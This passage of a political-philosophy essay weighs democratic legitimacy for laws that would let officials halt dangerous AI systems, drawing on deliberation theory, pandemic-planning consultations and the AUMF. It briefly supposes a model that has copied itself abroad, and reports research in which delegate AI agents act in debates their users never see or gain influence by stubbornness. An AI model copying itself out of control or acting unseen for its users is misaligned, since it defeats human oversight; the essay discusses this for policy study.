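The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks that Lafont's argument leaves out nearly everything between fully endorsing a law and deferring to it blindly. A patient who takes a prescribed drug usually hasn't studied the evidence for it, but she has judged that the doctor is competent and wants her to get better. Goodin thinks citizens can defer to political institutions in the same way. He also thinks that no real country could secure everyone's full endorsement, which the first premise seems to require.

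Lafont replies that rejecting one end of a spectrum does not commit anyone to the other end. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) accepts that a law can be legitimate even if some citizens think it mistaken, as long as it is reasonable. In her view, citizens need institutions that let them reopen the debate, including an effective legal right to contest a law. This makes the first premise much easier to accept, but it also brings Lafont closer to Gutmann and Thompson than the talk of "identifying with" laws suggests. A person who contests a law, loses and has to obey it has received a hearing, but may identify with the law no more than she did before.

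The American draft does badly even on this milder version, because it lets companies, but not users, contest an order. A hospital that depended on the system would have to look for help in another law.

Goodin also disputes the third premise, that people who defer in this way give up governing themselves. He imagines two citizens, one of whom has studied a proof by the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. For example, suppose three people vote on a series of proposals, and each is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way unless both of the others oppose her, which is 75% of the time. If every proposal needed all three votes, she would get her way 62.5% of the time. If one of the other two decided alone, she would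 get her way 50% of the time.

Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly, because she accepts majority rule in the expectation of getting decisions she would endorse. But this makes it harder to claim that bare majority procedure requires blind deference. The voter's advantage over a coin toss shrinks as the electorate grows. She would get her way about 54% of the time with 101 voters, but only about 50.004% of the time with 100 million. Lafont says that deference isn't blind if there is any reason to expect agreement, and that blindness has no degrees. If an advantage of 0.004 percentage points counts as a reason, majority rule hardly ever requires blind deference. Otherwise there must be some threshold, and Goodin seems right that blindness is a matter of degree.

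Because real opinions are not random, someone with common views can expect the majority to agree with her most of the time, while a member of a permanent minority can expect to lose repeatedly. Whether majority rule requires blind deference therefore seems to depend on who is deferring.

The other imaginary citizen cares most about correct decisions, and she defers to majorities because she thinks they are likely to be correct. Goodin counts this as self-government too, since the citizen has used her own judgment to choose the procedure. Lafont disagrees: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." She argues that to make a decision your own, you have to fit it together with everything else you believe, which requires knowing why it is correct. If a majority legalizes gene editing in embryos, for example, the reason might be that it is harmless or that its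 benefits outweigh serious risks, and these reasons have different implications for other laws.

The same is true of an order to halt an AI system. A user who knows only that the order was probably correct can't tell whether the system was about to cause a disaster or the company had lied to inspectors. So she can't tell what the order implies about the next system, or whether she should vote to keep the law. But she could learn the reason for the order a week later. If the police turn a driver back from a bridge, she can sensibly obey first and ask why afterwards. Lafont's argument shows that she has a right to an answer, but not that she must have it before she turns around.

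### Whether consent or fair procedure is enough

Jane Mansbridge raises a different doubt about the second premise. Lafont takes her to assume that citizens do not defer blindly if they authorize someone to decide and can later withdraw that authority. That assumption would considerably help defenders of a shutdown law, since Congress can repeal it.

Lafont answers that deference is still blind when people freely choose it. Citizens who let a dictator make all their political decisions would not be living in a democracy, even if they could revoke the arrangement later. The comparison shows that revocable consent is not enough for democracy. But a dictator decides everything, including matters that affect whether anyone can remove him, while a shutdown law covers one kind of decision. The less the law specifies about when the power applies and for how long, the more apt the comparison becomes.

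Jeremy Waldron and Richard Bellamy, whom Lafont calls deep pluralists, offer another reply in defense of majority procedure. They think political disagreement goes so deep that people can't expect to resolve it by reasoning, and should settle it with a fair vote. In Bellamy's view, people who lose such a vote think the decision is wrong, but "they do not disagree that it was rightfully made."

Lafont points out that people who challenge a law in court for violating their rights want a judge to strike it down, even if the legislature followed every rule. They clearly don't accept that the majority was entitled to pass it. People also go to court over the counting of votes, but no court will overturn an election because the winner has the wrong political program. People in democracies generally accept an election result on procedural grounds alone, but they don't accept every law that way.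 The minimalist argument therefore has a gap, because it infers the authority of whatever the winners enact from the authority of the election.

It is less clear how much this helps Lafont. Waldron opposes letting judges strike down laws, so he can reply that the practice ought to change. Even supporters of the practice usually expect everyone to obey a law while the case is pending. Under the American draft, a company would have to keep its system switched off during its appeal. The right to contest an order would therefore not settle who has authority in the first few days, when it matters most.

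### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, offers the most useful objection to the claim that rule by experts demands blind deference. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Christiano (2020) traces citizens' ignorance of politics to the division of labor in modern society, where most people spend their time on other things. His model of democracy also divides political labor. Citizens choose their society's aims and how to balance them, and experts work out how to achieve those aims.

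For a shutdown law, citizens might decide how much disruption they would accept to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Engineers would decide which measurements reveal the danger and how to switch a system off safely. This division makes the public's task manageable because voters can weigh safety against disruption without knowing anything about data centers.

Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, accepts this division but adds complications. First, rights limit the means as well as the aims. A shutdown might be the most efficient way to stop a dangerous system, but also cut off patients who speak through it or a political party that campaigns with it. Because a method can work perfectly and still wrong someone, citizens can't leave the means entirely to engineers.

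The second complication is risk. Governments choose experts for their knowledge, not their values, so experts have no special right to decide which risks other people should run. Lafont, writing in 2020, uses the pandemic as an example. Epidemiologists could predict how many people would die under different policies, and economists could estimate the damage to businesses. But neither could say how much economic damage was worth accepting to save lives, or how much danger nurses should face.

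Lafont allows experts to make some important decisions. For example, a central bank may set interest rates as long as an inclusive public process has first settled the goals and priorities that guide it, such as avoiding high unemployment and inflation. The question for a capability trigger is whether a legislature can give an AI agency comparable instructions.

### Whether "dangerous enough to halt" is a technical finding

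Suppose engineers test a new model under a capability trigger and make the technical finding that it can carry out most of the research needed to train its successor. The statement that the model is dangerous enough to halt also contains a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, even though it sounds just as technical.

Suppose ten models in a group of 100 are dangerous, and a test gives each model a score out of 100. The figures are invented, but any imperfect test creates a similar choice.

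| Halt models that score above | Dangerous models halted | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The lower cutoff catches three more dangerous models but causes 18 more needless shutdowns, or six for each additional dangerous model caught. Engineers can produce these numbers, but they can't determine which cutoff is better from the numbers alone, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with shutting down a harmless one.

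An example from Oregon shows how easily a calculation can obscure such judgments. Gutmann and Thompson describe how, in the early 1990s, a state commission ranked several hundred medical conditions and treatments to decide what a public health program for poor residents would pay for. The commission relied mainly on costs and benefits, and it ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, it held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new version was better. When legislators saw what the program would still have to cut, they found more money for it. The public had objected to the priorities in the original ranking, though nobody had shown that its arithmetic was wrong.

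The process itself had a serious flaw, because the poor residents the program served were largely absent from the discussions. A consultation about AI shutdowns could easily have the same flaw if it included AI companies and safety researchers but not the people who would lose the service.

Christiano's division of labor still holds despite the hidden value judgment, but the legislature has to address that judgment in the law. A law could state roughly how many needless shutdowns the country will accept to catch one more dangerous model, or describe the balance in words and give examples. Engineers could then move the cutoff as models and tests changed, without changing the aim. A law that only told the Secretary to halt "dangerous" models would leave him to decide both how to measure danger and what balance to strike.

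The division between aims and means will work less well if nobody knows how likely a disaster is. A capability jump would produce systems unlike any that engineers had tested, so their estimates of that risk might differ by a factor of ten or more. The outcome would then depend largely on whose estimate was used, and an official could choose one on political grounds while appearing to follow the science. Lafont admits that aims and means are hard to separate, especially when experts disagree.

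Gutmann and Thompson suggest two conditions for relying on experts. The experts should explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and citizens should have some independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or a system in which experts check each other. A good record will be hard to find for an unprecedented event, so a capability trigger should depend on several teams of evaluators who have reason to look for one another's mistakes. The official should publish the teams' disagreements along with the order.

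Lafont would also look to political parties, which have the staff to understand specialists and an incentive to explain what is at stake in plain language. But parties, like reporters, have little reason to explain the choices hidden in a law that both sides support.

### The strictest and the most moderate requirements

Lafont defends the strictest position of these philosophers, which is that political decisions should respond to what Lafont calls considered public opinion. To form such an opinion, people must be aware of the issue, have access to evidence, and work out what the alternatives are and what is at stake, so telling a pollster that a shutdown power sounds like a good idea is not enough.

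For a contingency plan, the strict standard would require a wide public debate about the plan's aims before the legislature adopted it. People would need to have considered how much risk to accept, who might lose a service and for how long, and whether one official should decide, but they would not need to know how the tests worked. The plan would have to follow from the opinions they formed, and everyone it affected, including users, would need an effective way to contest it. None of the three proposals from 2026 has yet had such a debate.

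Such a debate could take years, and a capability jump might come first. Officials might then stretch an unrelated statute, as the Commerce Department did, so the strict standard could lead to less deliberation than a hurried law would. The standard's defenders can fairly reply that a contingency plan is the one kind of emergency measure a country can discuss before the emergency, so a legislature that adopts one in a quiet year can hardly claim it lacked time.

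The most moderate standard, which is close to Gutmann and Thompson's, would require much less of the public and about as much of officials. Legislators would publish the plan, explain it in terms the user could follow, answer people's objections, and say why a single official should hold the power. After using the power, the official would have to give reasons that others could check. The law would also stay open to revision. The British clause comes fairly close to meeting the requirement for reasons afterwards, since it calls for a prompt report to Parliament. The American draft would need at least a deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress, and a date on which an order lapses unless someone justifies it again.

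Under the moderate standard, the user who first heard of the law from a shutdown notice has no complaint if she can look up the reasons and find that legislators took objections like hers seriously. Under the strict standard, she still has a complaint if most other people hadn't heard of the law either.

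## Mini-publics: whether a few informed citizens can stand in for the rest

Most people will never study a shutdown law, but a few hundred could do so over a weekend in a mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and report their judgment. If the group resembles the country, its report may show what other people would have thought with the same time and information. It is less clear whether the report gives everyone else a reason to accept a plan they have never heard of.

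### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed one of the best-known kinds of mini-public, the deliberative poll. A poll on a shutdown law would go roughly like this:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population and ask these people what they know and think about the law.
2. They invite the same people to take part in a discussion, usually for pay.
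3. Participants read a briefing with the main arguments for and against the law. Specialists with different views have checked it for balance.
4. They discuss the law in small groups, with a moderator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
5. Each group chooses questions to put to a panel of experts.
6. Participants answer the original questions again. A control group that did not take part answers them too.

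The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the deliberation. Suppose support for letting the Secretary act alone falls from 60% to 45% among participants, but a scandal about the Secretary breaks the same week and support in the control group falls from 60% to 55%. The deliberation then probably accounts for 10 points of the 15-point drop.

Fishkin claims that the final answers show what the public would think if it were well informed. An ordinary poll can't show this, because many respondents have never considered the question. The 86% of voters who told a pollster they wanted a guaranteed shutdown ability might feel differently after hearing from a hospital that depends on AI.

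The claim depends on a representative sample and a balanced briefing. Most people decline invitations to take part, and those who accept may be more interested in politics or find it easier to get time off. Organizers can compare participants' initial answers with those of people who didn't attend, but this won't reveal differences they didn't ask about. An accurate briefing can still be unbalanced in its emphasis. One that described a rogue AI system in vivid detail but gave hospitals a single line could push participants toward the law.

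### Citizens judge pandemic plans in advance

Starting in 2005, American health officials and their partners asked ordinary people several times about plans for a future flu pandemic. The participants were volunteers, so these projects were not strictly mini-publics. But they are a good test of whether citizens can judge an emergency plan in advance, and of what officials do with their judgments.

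The 2005 Public Engagement Pilot Project on Pandemic Influenza asked who should get vaccine first if there wasn't enough. Its report, *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices* (2005), says that about 300 people took part, including about 50 representatives of interested organizations and consultants, 101 citizens who met for a day in Atlanta, and about 160 others who reviewed the results in Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon.

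When members of the Atlanta group individually ranked five goals, 65 put limiting the wider effects on society first and 11 put saving the people most at risk first. In practice, limiting these effects meant vaccinating people such as ambulance crews and utility workers before many of those most likely to die. The other groups largely agreed, provided the government used as few doses as possible for this purpose and kept the rest for people at high risk. Two federal expert committees, which deliberated separately, gave more weight to protecting high-risk people. Surveys before and after the meetings showed that participants had changed their opinions about both the goals and the priority groups.

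The federal pandemic plan of November 2005 published the experts' priorities but noted the public's concern with keeping society running. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, a federal workgroup reconsidered these priorities in 2006 and used public consultations as one source of advice. The University of Nebraska Public Policy Center (2008) evaluated four more citizen meetings from this period, in New Mexico, New York, Wisconsin and North Carolina. The 2008 guidance moved closer to the citizens' ranking, with many health and emergency workers in its top tier.

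When Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, federal advisers recommended them first for health workers and residents of nursing homes, then for frontline essential workers and people aged 75 and over. The advisers were responding to a different disease, so although this order looks like a compromise between the citizens and the experts of 2005, it is weak evidence that the citizens had any influence.

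A project in the fall of 2006 considered more drastic measures. According to The Keystone Center's *The Public Engagement Project on Community Control Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (2007), 259 citizens in four cities discussed a package of five:

- encouraging sick people to stay at home
- encouraging healthy people who lived with them to stay at home too
- canceling large gatherings
- closing schools and large day care centers for an extended period
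- changing work patterns to keep people apart

Each measure had broad support, but support for the whole package ranged from 30% in Seattle to 96% in Lincoln, Nebraska. The organizers did not know why. Their overall figure of 64% is the average of the four cities' percentages. Only 34 people came to the Lincoln meeting, so counting every participant equally lowers it to about 60%. The 66-point gap between Seattle and Lincoln matters more because it makes it hard to say what "the informed public" thought. Participants were also unusually well educated. About 34% of those who described their education had a graduate degree, compared with 5% of people in the four communities.

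Participants found several measures more acceptable after the discussion, including canceling events and isolating sick people at home. Federal guidance listed the project among its sources but did not explicitly adopt its 13 recommendations, which included changing workplace rules so that people could afford to stay home. In 2020, states closed schools and banned large gatherings, as most participants had favored. Many states also ordered healthy people to stay at home and businesses to close, which went well beyond the package. Officials could therefore cite the project to support only some of these measures.

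In a later project on H1N1 flu vaccination, citizens' opinions shifted when the organizers changed the assumed severity of the disease, according to The Keystone Center's *The Public Engagement Project on the H1N1 Pandemic Influenza Vaccination Program* (2009). Citizens judge a contingency plan for the emergency that the organizers describe. A mini-public on a shutdown law should therefore consider several emergencies, such as a malfunctioning chatbot and a model that has copied itself abroad. If its answers differ, the law may need different rules for each emergency.

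### Who should get a ventilator

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums held between 2012 and 2014 to help Maryland plan for a ventilator shortage in a flu pandemic. The 324 participants discussed who should get a ventilator if there were too few. Eight forums were for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. The researchers kept the two groups apart so that deference to professionals wouldn't distort the discussion. They recruited people through advertisements, flyers and local networks because they couldn't afford a random sample.

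Participants read about a disaster scenario and six principles for choosing between patients, discussed them in groups of five to nine, and questioned experts whom the organizers had told to stick to facts. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) then proposed a plan for the state. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) explains how the plan treated each principle.

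| Give priority to | Would use it often or always | Would use it first | Place in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likeliest to survive the illness | 71% | 31% | Main basis of the score |
| Those likely to live longest afterwards | 56% | 38% | Counts only against people expected to live less than a year |
| Those of most value to others in a pandemic | 48% | 17% | Left out, except for a point for some pregnant patients |
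| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 30% | 3% | Tie-breaker |
| Those who came first | 21% | 10% | Possible tie-breaker |
| Winners of a lottery | 4% | 1% | Possible tie-breaker |

The planners left out a patient's value to others partly because bioethicists generally oppose using a triage score to give frontline workers priority. Citizens cared more than experts did about keeping useful people at work, as they had with the flu vaccine in 2005.

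The planners also made little use of life expectancy, the most common first choice, but this time in response to participants' worries. Some people have shorter lives because they have had worse health care, and a rule that favored long lives would penalize them again. Black participants had about a third of white participants' odds of wanting to use this principle often or always, after adjusting for age, sex and location. Adopting the most popular answer would have overridden the people with the most reason to object to it.

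The hardest question Biddison and colleagues asked was whether staff should ever take a ventilator from a patient who would die without it in order to save someone else. After the discussion, 63% said yes, 22% said no and 15% were unsure. Of the roughly 245 people who answered both before and after, 122 changed their answer. Elson and colleagues describe this as people coming to accept the practice, but the figure includes changes in any direction. There was no control group, so some people might have changed their answer to such a difficult question even without the discussion.

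Still, so much change in opinion in half a day suggests that first reactions are a poor guide to what people think after discussion, and that some of the new opinions were fragile. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic*, a study of Canadian town halls on a similar question, quotes a participant who began with a clear view and later remarked on "how completely confused I am now."

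Maryland never adopted the 2017 plan. When Covid-19 arrived, a group of hospital systems turned it into a working version. In late March, Conduit Street's *Task Force Develops Triage Plan to Address Potential Crush of Coronavirus Patients* (2020) reported that this version would go to the governor for approval. According to Elson and colleagues, the governor did not endorse any version and put the plan on hold until hospitals needed it. Only some hospitals received a draft. The hospital systems gave a copy to a statewide ethics group but asked it not to share the document.

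Gwon had helped run the forums and presumably wanted the state to use the results, so he may be harder on the governor in this account than a neutral observer would be. But participants had asked for rules that were "widely known, transparent, clear, and known ahead of time," and they did not get them. The forums informed 324 people, yet most patients whom the plan might have affected in 2020 could not find out what it said.

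### Two deliberations on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since used deliberative polls to study AI policy. Its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The subject was the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Emergency powers were not on the agenda, so the results can't show whether informed citizens would support a shutdown law.

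The design is still a useful model, though sample size limits its precision. If opinion on a question is evenly divided, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 9 percentage points between the final answers of the national participants and those of their control group. Between the two Colorado groups, the gap could be up to about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more precise, but 52 people are too few to detect a modest change reliably.

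A month later, the lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about how AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, should behave. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to meet conditions, such as getting the user's approval before completing an action. The project's partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in the answer, but academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials.

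Conditional answers like these would be especially useful for a shutdown law. A mini-public could say whether its support depends on a judge's approval, an expiry date or a backup system for hospitals. Legislators would learn much more from this than from a poll showing how many voters like the idea of an off switch.

### Whether a random sample has authority

Suppose 500 randomly selected Americans studied the AI Kill Switch Act for a weekend and 70% of them supported it. The user who first learned of the law from a shutdown notice then hears the result. Some theorists would let a group like this make the law, while others think she has no obligation to follow the group's decision.

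The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would let such groups make laws. In *Against Elections* (2014), Guerrero argues that elections produce good laws only if voters can monitor officials, and that most voters know too little to do this. Powerful interests therefore capture the officials, who also neglect problems that will appear after the next election. Guerrero would replace the general legislature with many smaller ones, each dealing with a single issue. Several hundred randomly chosen citizens would serve in each for a few years and learn from experts before deciding.

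This proposal is attractive for contingency planning because voters reward politicians for disaster relief much more than for preparedness, and someone who can't run for reelection loses nothing by paying for rehearsals and backup systems. But she also has little to fear if she does the job badly. Guerrero also has to say who would choose the experts, since 300 people who are new to a subject may depend heavily on whoever briefs them. A minimalist would object that voters could not remove these legislators. An American adult would also have less than one chance in 800,000 of replacing one of them in any particular draw of 300 seats.

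Lafont regards deference to a random group as blind, even if the group resembles everyone else when it arrives. She argues that deliberation is supposed to change its members' minds, so the better it works, the less their final opinions match those of people who weren't there. In Maryland, half of those who answered twice changed their answer about removing a ventilator, and more than a third still did not say yes at the end. An outsider who objected to the practice could not tell whether she would have changed her mind too. Likewise, the user can't tell whether she would have been among the 70% who supported the shutdown law.

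Fishkin could answer that she should at least think it more likely that she would have agreed with the 70%. That is reasonable if she knows nothing else about herself. But if she depends on an AI system to speak, or runs a business that would fail after a week without one, the overall percentage is a poor guide to what she would have concluded. Results for people in her position would help, though a sample of 500 may contain only a few of them.

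*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that deference to a random assembly need not be blind if other institutions check the assembly. An elected chamber might have to approve its laws, or citizens might be able to veto them in a referendum. These checks would give the public warning and some control, but they would also make the assembly's authority depend partly on elections or referendums, which would bring back the problem of inattentive voters.

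Lafont does not object to mini-publics that alert other citizens, challenge officials or start a debate about a problem before it becomes urgent. Contingency plans need this early debate. On this view, the 500 people should try to persuade the public with their reasons, and the legislature should not treat their vote as a substitute for the public's.

In a 2015 article, Mark Warren and John Gastil, two scholars of democratic deliberation, think that citizens who lack the time to study an issue can reasonably trust a mini-public to guide them, even if they don't follow its reasoning. Its members are ordinary citizens who have learned about the subject and have no office to protect or product to sell. Voters can rely on a cue under roughly these conditions, so a mini-public's opposition to a shutdown bill would be easier to interpret than an AI company's.

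The user could still ignore the advice, so this kind of trust doesn't conflict much with Lafont's view. But advice is most useful to someone who has a decision to make. In a referendum, she could vote as the mini-public recommends. If Congress decides, she can only write to her representative or remember it at the next election, provided she has heard about the advice.

### What everyone else learns

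Participants in the 2005 and 2006 flu projects expected the process to increase public support for the final decision. This is weak evidence about the public, because the participants had spent hours in the meetings and mostly thought well of them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research that people more readily accept an unwelcome decision if they believe the process was fair and inclusive, but people who have never heard of the process can't form that belief.

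Informing the public of a meeting's results can be surprisingly hard, as the Atlanta meeting showed. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, a partner in the project, covered the event but got the ranking of the goals wrong and had to publish a correction.

Starting in 2010, Oregon convened small panels of randomly selected voters to study particular ballot measures for several days, then printed their conclusions in the official pamphlet that goes to every voter. Gastil and other researchers found that voters who read a panel's statement learned from it, although many voters didn't know the panels existed. A legislature could similarly send every household a one-page statement from a mini-public before voting on a shutdown law.

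The effect may not last. In 2004, an assembly of 160 randomly selected people in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system. In a referendum the next year, 58% of voters supported it, short of the 60% it needed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% supported it. One plausible reason is that fewer voters remembered the assembly, though much else had changed by then. A contingency plan could easily go unused for more than four years, so a legislature that relied on a mini-public would probably have to convene a new one from time to time.

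### AI agents that deliberate for absent citizens

Enríquez and colleagues point out that the cost of moderators, sampling and venues limits deliberative polls to a few hundred people. In 2026, researchers tested a way around this limit. An AI agent learns a person's views and argues for them while the person does something else.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed group statements. The user can correct or withdraw any of this, and a weekly email highlights one recent action. But the agent may take part in many debates the user doesn't know about.

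Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that the site's agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview about the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar texts don't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the content came from the underlying AI models rather than the users. Apparent broad public agreement in a debate among such agents might therefore mostly reflect what language models tend to write.

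Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people in the United States to help divide budgets between AI safety priorities. Each person tried three ways of taking part, in random order. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 for sending an agent to speak for them, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Participants rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves. These ratings measure only perceived legitimacy, and no one discussed anything with other people. When asked to compare agents with a human discussion, participants were evenly split.

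In nearly 6,000 simulated debates, an agent had more influence on the group's budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Its influence also depended on which AI model it used. This is a problem for equality, because a citizen who knew it could gain influence over other people by making her agent long-winded and stubborn. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. When agents drafted policy statements instead of budgets, they agreed so quickly that every debate ended at the earliest possible point. Debates that short would be a poor way to find the flaws in a shutdown law.

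Anthis and colleagues want AI agents to amplify human participation, not replace it. Enríquez and colleagues are more cautious and argue that AI should help people find information and express their views but stay out of formal decisions. They think people have to take part themselves for deliberation to change their minds or help them understand their opponents.

The experiment suggests that agents can supply some attention. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents had debated, compared with 15.4 points after they had joined a discussion themselves. But the researchers had asked participants to go through the whole process and answer questions afterwards. People who use an agent to save time may never look at what it did.

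Lafont's definition of blind deference makes accuracy important too. If an agent reliably decided as its user would after considering the evidence, she would have some reason to trust it. But the agent would have to predict how discussion would change her mind, which is much harder than repeating what she said in an interview. Even a perfect agent would be only one participant among many, so she could still face a decision that she had no reason to expect.

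An agent could do more for her by reporting back before Congress votes. It could warn her that the Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order, explain how a week without her AI tools would affect her work, and ask whether she wants to contact her representative. If it debated the bill on her behalf without telling her, she would still first learn of the law from the shutdown notice.

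## Precommitment, open-ended authorization and approval after the fact

A defender of quiet planning has two more answers for the user who first learns of the law from a shutdown notice. The first is that a decision made early, before anyone is frightened or knows what they stand to lose, needs less consent than one made in a crisis. The second is that she and her representatives can still approve or condemn the shutdown afterward.

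### The case for deciding early

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which someone makes a decision now so that she is more likely to carry out another later. Elster adds that she has to change something in the outside world. For example, a drinker who wants to stop after two glasses can bind herself by leaving her wallet at home, but not just by resolving to stop.

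A legislature might bind itself to guard against two opposite mistakes. It might hesitate too long in an emergency, so it gives an official the power to act before one begins. It might also panic and hand over too much power, so it sets limits while its members are calm. The survey of Hungarians during the pandemic supports the second worry, since people cared less about an end date when conditions were bad.

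In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give a different reason for deciding early. People choosing a general rule often can't tell whether it will help or hurt them in later cases, so even selfish people have a reason to want a rule that is fair to everyone. Farmers and townspeople may be able to agree on when an official can open a spillway if nobody knows which river will flood next, but they probably can't once the water is rising above one valley.

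Buchanan and Tullock also explain how such a person would choose how many people must agree to a decision. She would compare the harm that other people's decisions might do to her, which falls as more people have to agree, with the burden of reaching agreement, which rises. The best rule gives the lowest total of the two. The figures below, which are invented, apply this to an AI shutdown order. They count any harm that happens while the legislature argues as part of the burden of reaching agreement.

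| Who must agree | Cost of bad orders | Cost of agreement, first day | Total, first day | Cost of agreement, after two months | Total, after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 40 | 5 | 45 | 2 | 42 |
| A majority of legislators | 20 | 50 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Four-fifths of legislators | 5 | 90 | 95 | 12 | 17 |

On the first day, letting one official decide is the least harmful rule, because waiting for a vote could be disastrous. Two months later, the legislature has had time to meet, and requiring a four-fifths vote is the least harmful rule. So someone who didn't know how the law would affect her might reasonably let an official act alone at first, but she would have no reason to let that continue for years.

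This reasoning is weaker for people who already know how the plan would affect them. The families in the valley know that they live below the dike, and a patient who speaks through an AI system knows that a shutdown would silence him. Planning further ahead helps, since few people can say how much they will depend on AI in 15 years. But legislators also know less about what AI systems will be like then, so their decision may be more impartial but less informed. A voter who never heard of the plan also hasn't agreed to it, and a defender can claim at most that she would have agreed if asked.

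### Whether a society can tie itself to the mast

Jeremy Waldron, whose defense of majority voting came up in the dispute with Lafont, criticizes the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will destroy his judgment, so he has good reason to distrust what he will want later. Waldron contrasts him with Bridget, who wavers between religious views. In a period of firm belief, she locks up her theology books and gives a friend the keys. Months later, she has doubts and asks for the keys back. It isn't obvious that the friend should refuse, because Bridget may be thinking at least as carefully now as she was then.

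Societies are usually more like Bridget than Ulysses, except that the people who want the books back may not be the ones who locked them away. If a majority passes a shutdown law and a later majority opposes using it, the later majority may have panicked about the economic cost, or it may have learned something the earlier one didn't know. Comparing the earlier majority to Ulysses assumes that the later majority's judgment is impaired, which is the point in dispute.

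Waldron also points out that a rope exercises no judgment, whereas a constitution that leaves its limits to judges hands the decision to other people, who may disagree about what the limits mean. The same is true of a contingency plan, especially one with a vague trigger. Congress might think it was binding itself to a careful policy when it was leaving the decision to whichever Secretary was in office.

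Elster himself came to doubt the analogy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepts that the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as rival parties or later majorities, and he no longer treats a constitution as a typical case of self-binding. A society can also usually undo its own rules, so nothing outside it holds it in place as the mast held Ulysses. A time limit can still protect people from a frightened majority, even if the legislators who voted for it only wanted to constrain their opponents. But it needs a justification that those opponents could accept, and the claim that legislators are only binding themselves does not provide one.

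In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), Dennis Thompson, Gutmann's coauthor, argues that democracies favor people who are alive and voting now. He wants today's citizens to act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving future majorities at least as much control over their own decisions as citizens have today, rather than to guess what those majorities will want. By this test, a shutdown law should be easy to amend and should automatically come up for another vote. Thompson's argument can also support having a plan, because a disaster that nobody prepared for could leave later majorities with very few choices.

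Deciding early therefore makes a legislature's judgment more trustworthy in some ways, but the legislature still needs just as much consent. If anything it needs more, because legislators have time to consult the public when there is no emergency, and they are deciding for people who will have had no part in the vote.

### Sixty words and twenty-five years

The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force shows how far a law's use can move from what legislators thought they had approved. Congress passed it on September 14, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, so it wasn't a contingency plan for those attacks. But presidents have treated it ever since as advance authorization for operations that nobody discussed at the time. It is also an open-ended authorization, one that leaves its trigger, permitted action or duration largely to the official who uses it.

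The 60-word sentence that grants the power lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" were responsible for the 9/11 attacks or harbored those responsible, in order to prevent further terrorism by them. It names no country or group and has no end date. Grimmett (2006), in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, notes that earlier authorizations had covered nations but never "organizations or persons."

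Congress narrowed the authorization that the White House requested. According to Grimmett, the administration's first draft, dated September 12, would also have let the president "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression." Key legislators objected, and the final text left this out. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration also asked to add words extending the authorization to force used inside the United States. By his account he refused, though the exchange does not appear in the official record of the debate.

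Congress still gave the text very little formal scrutiny. Party leaders negotiated it directly with the White House, so no committee reported on it. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1, with Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, voting against. The House also rejected a motion to require the president to report every 60 days on his use of the power. The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere* recalls that Trent Lott, the Senate minority leader, thought the text was broad enough to deal with the threat and "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits.

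Presidents then used it for more and more:

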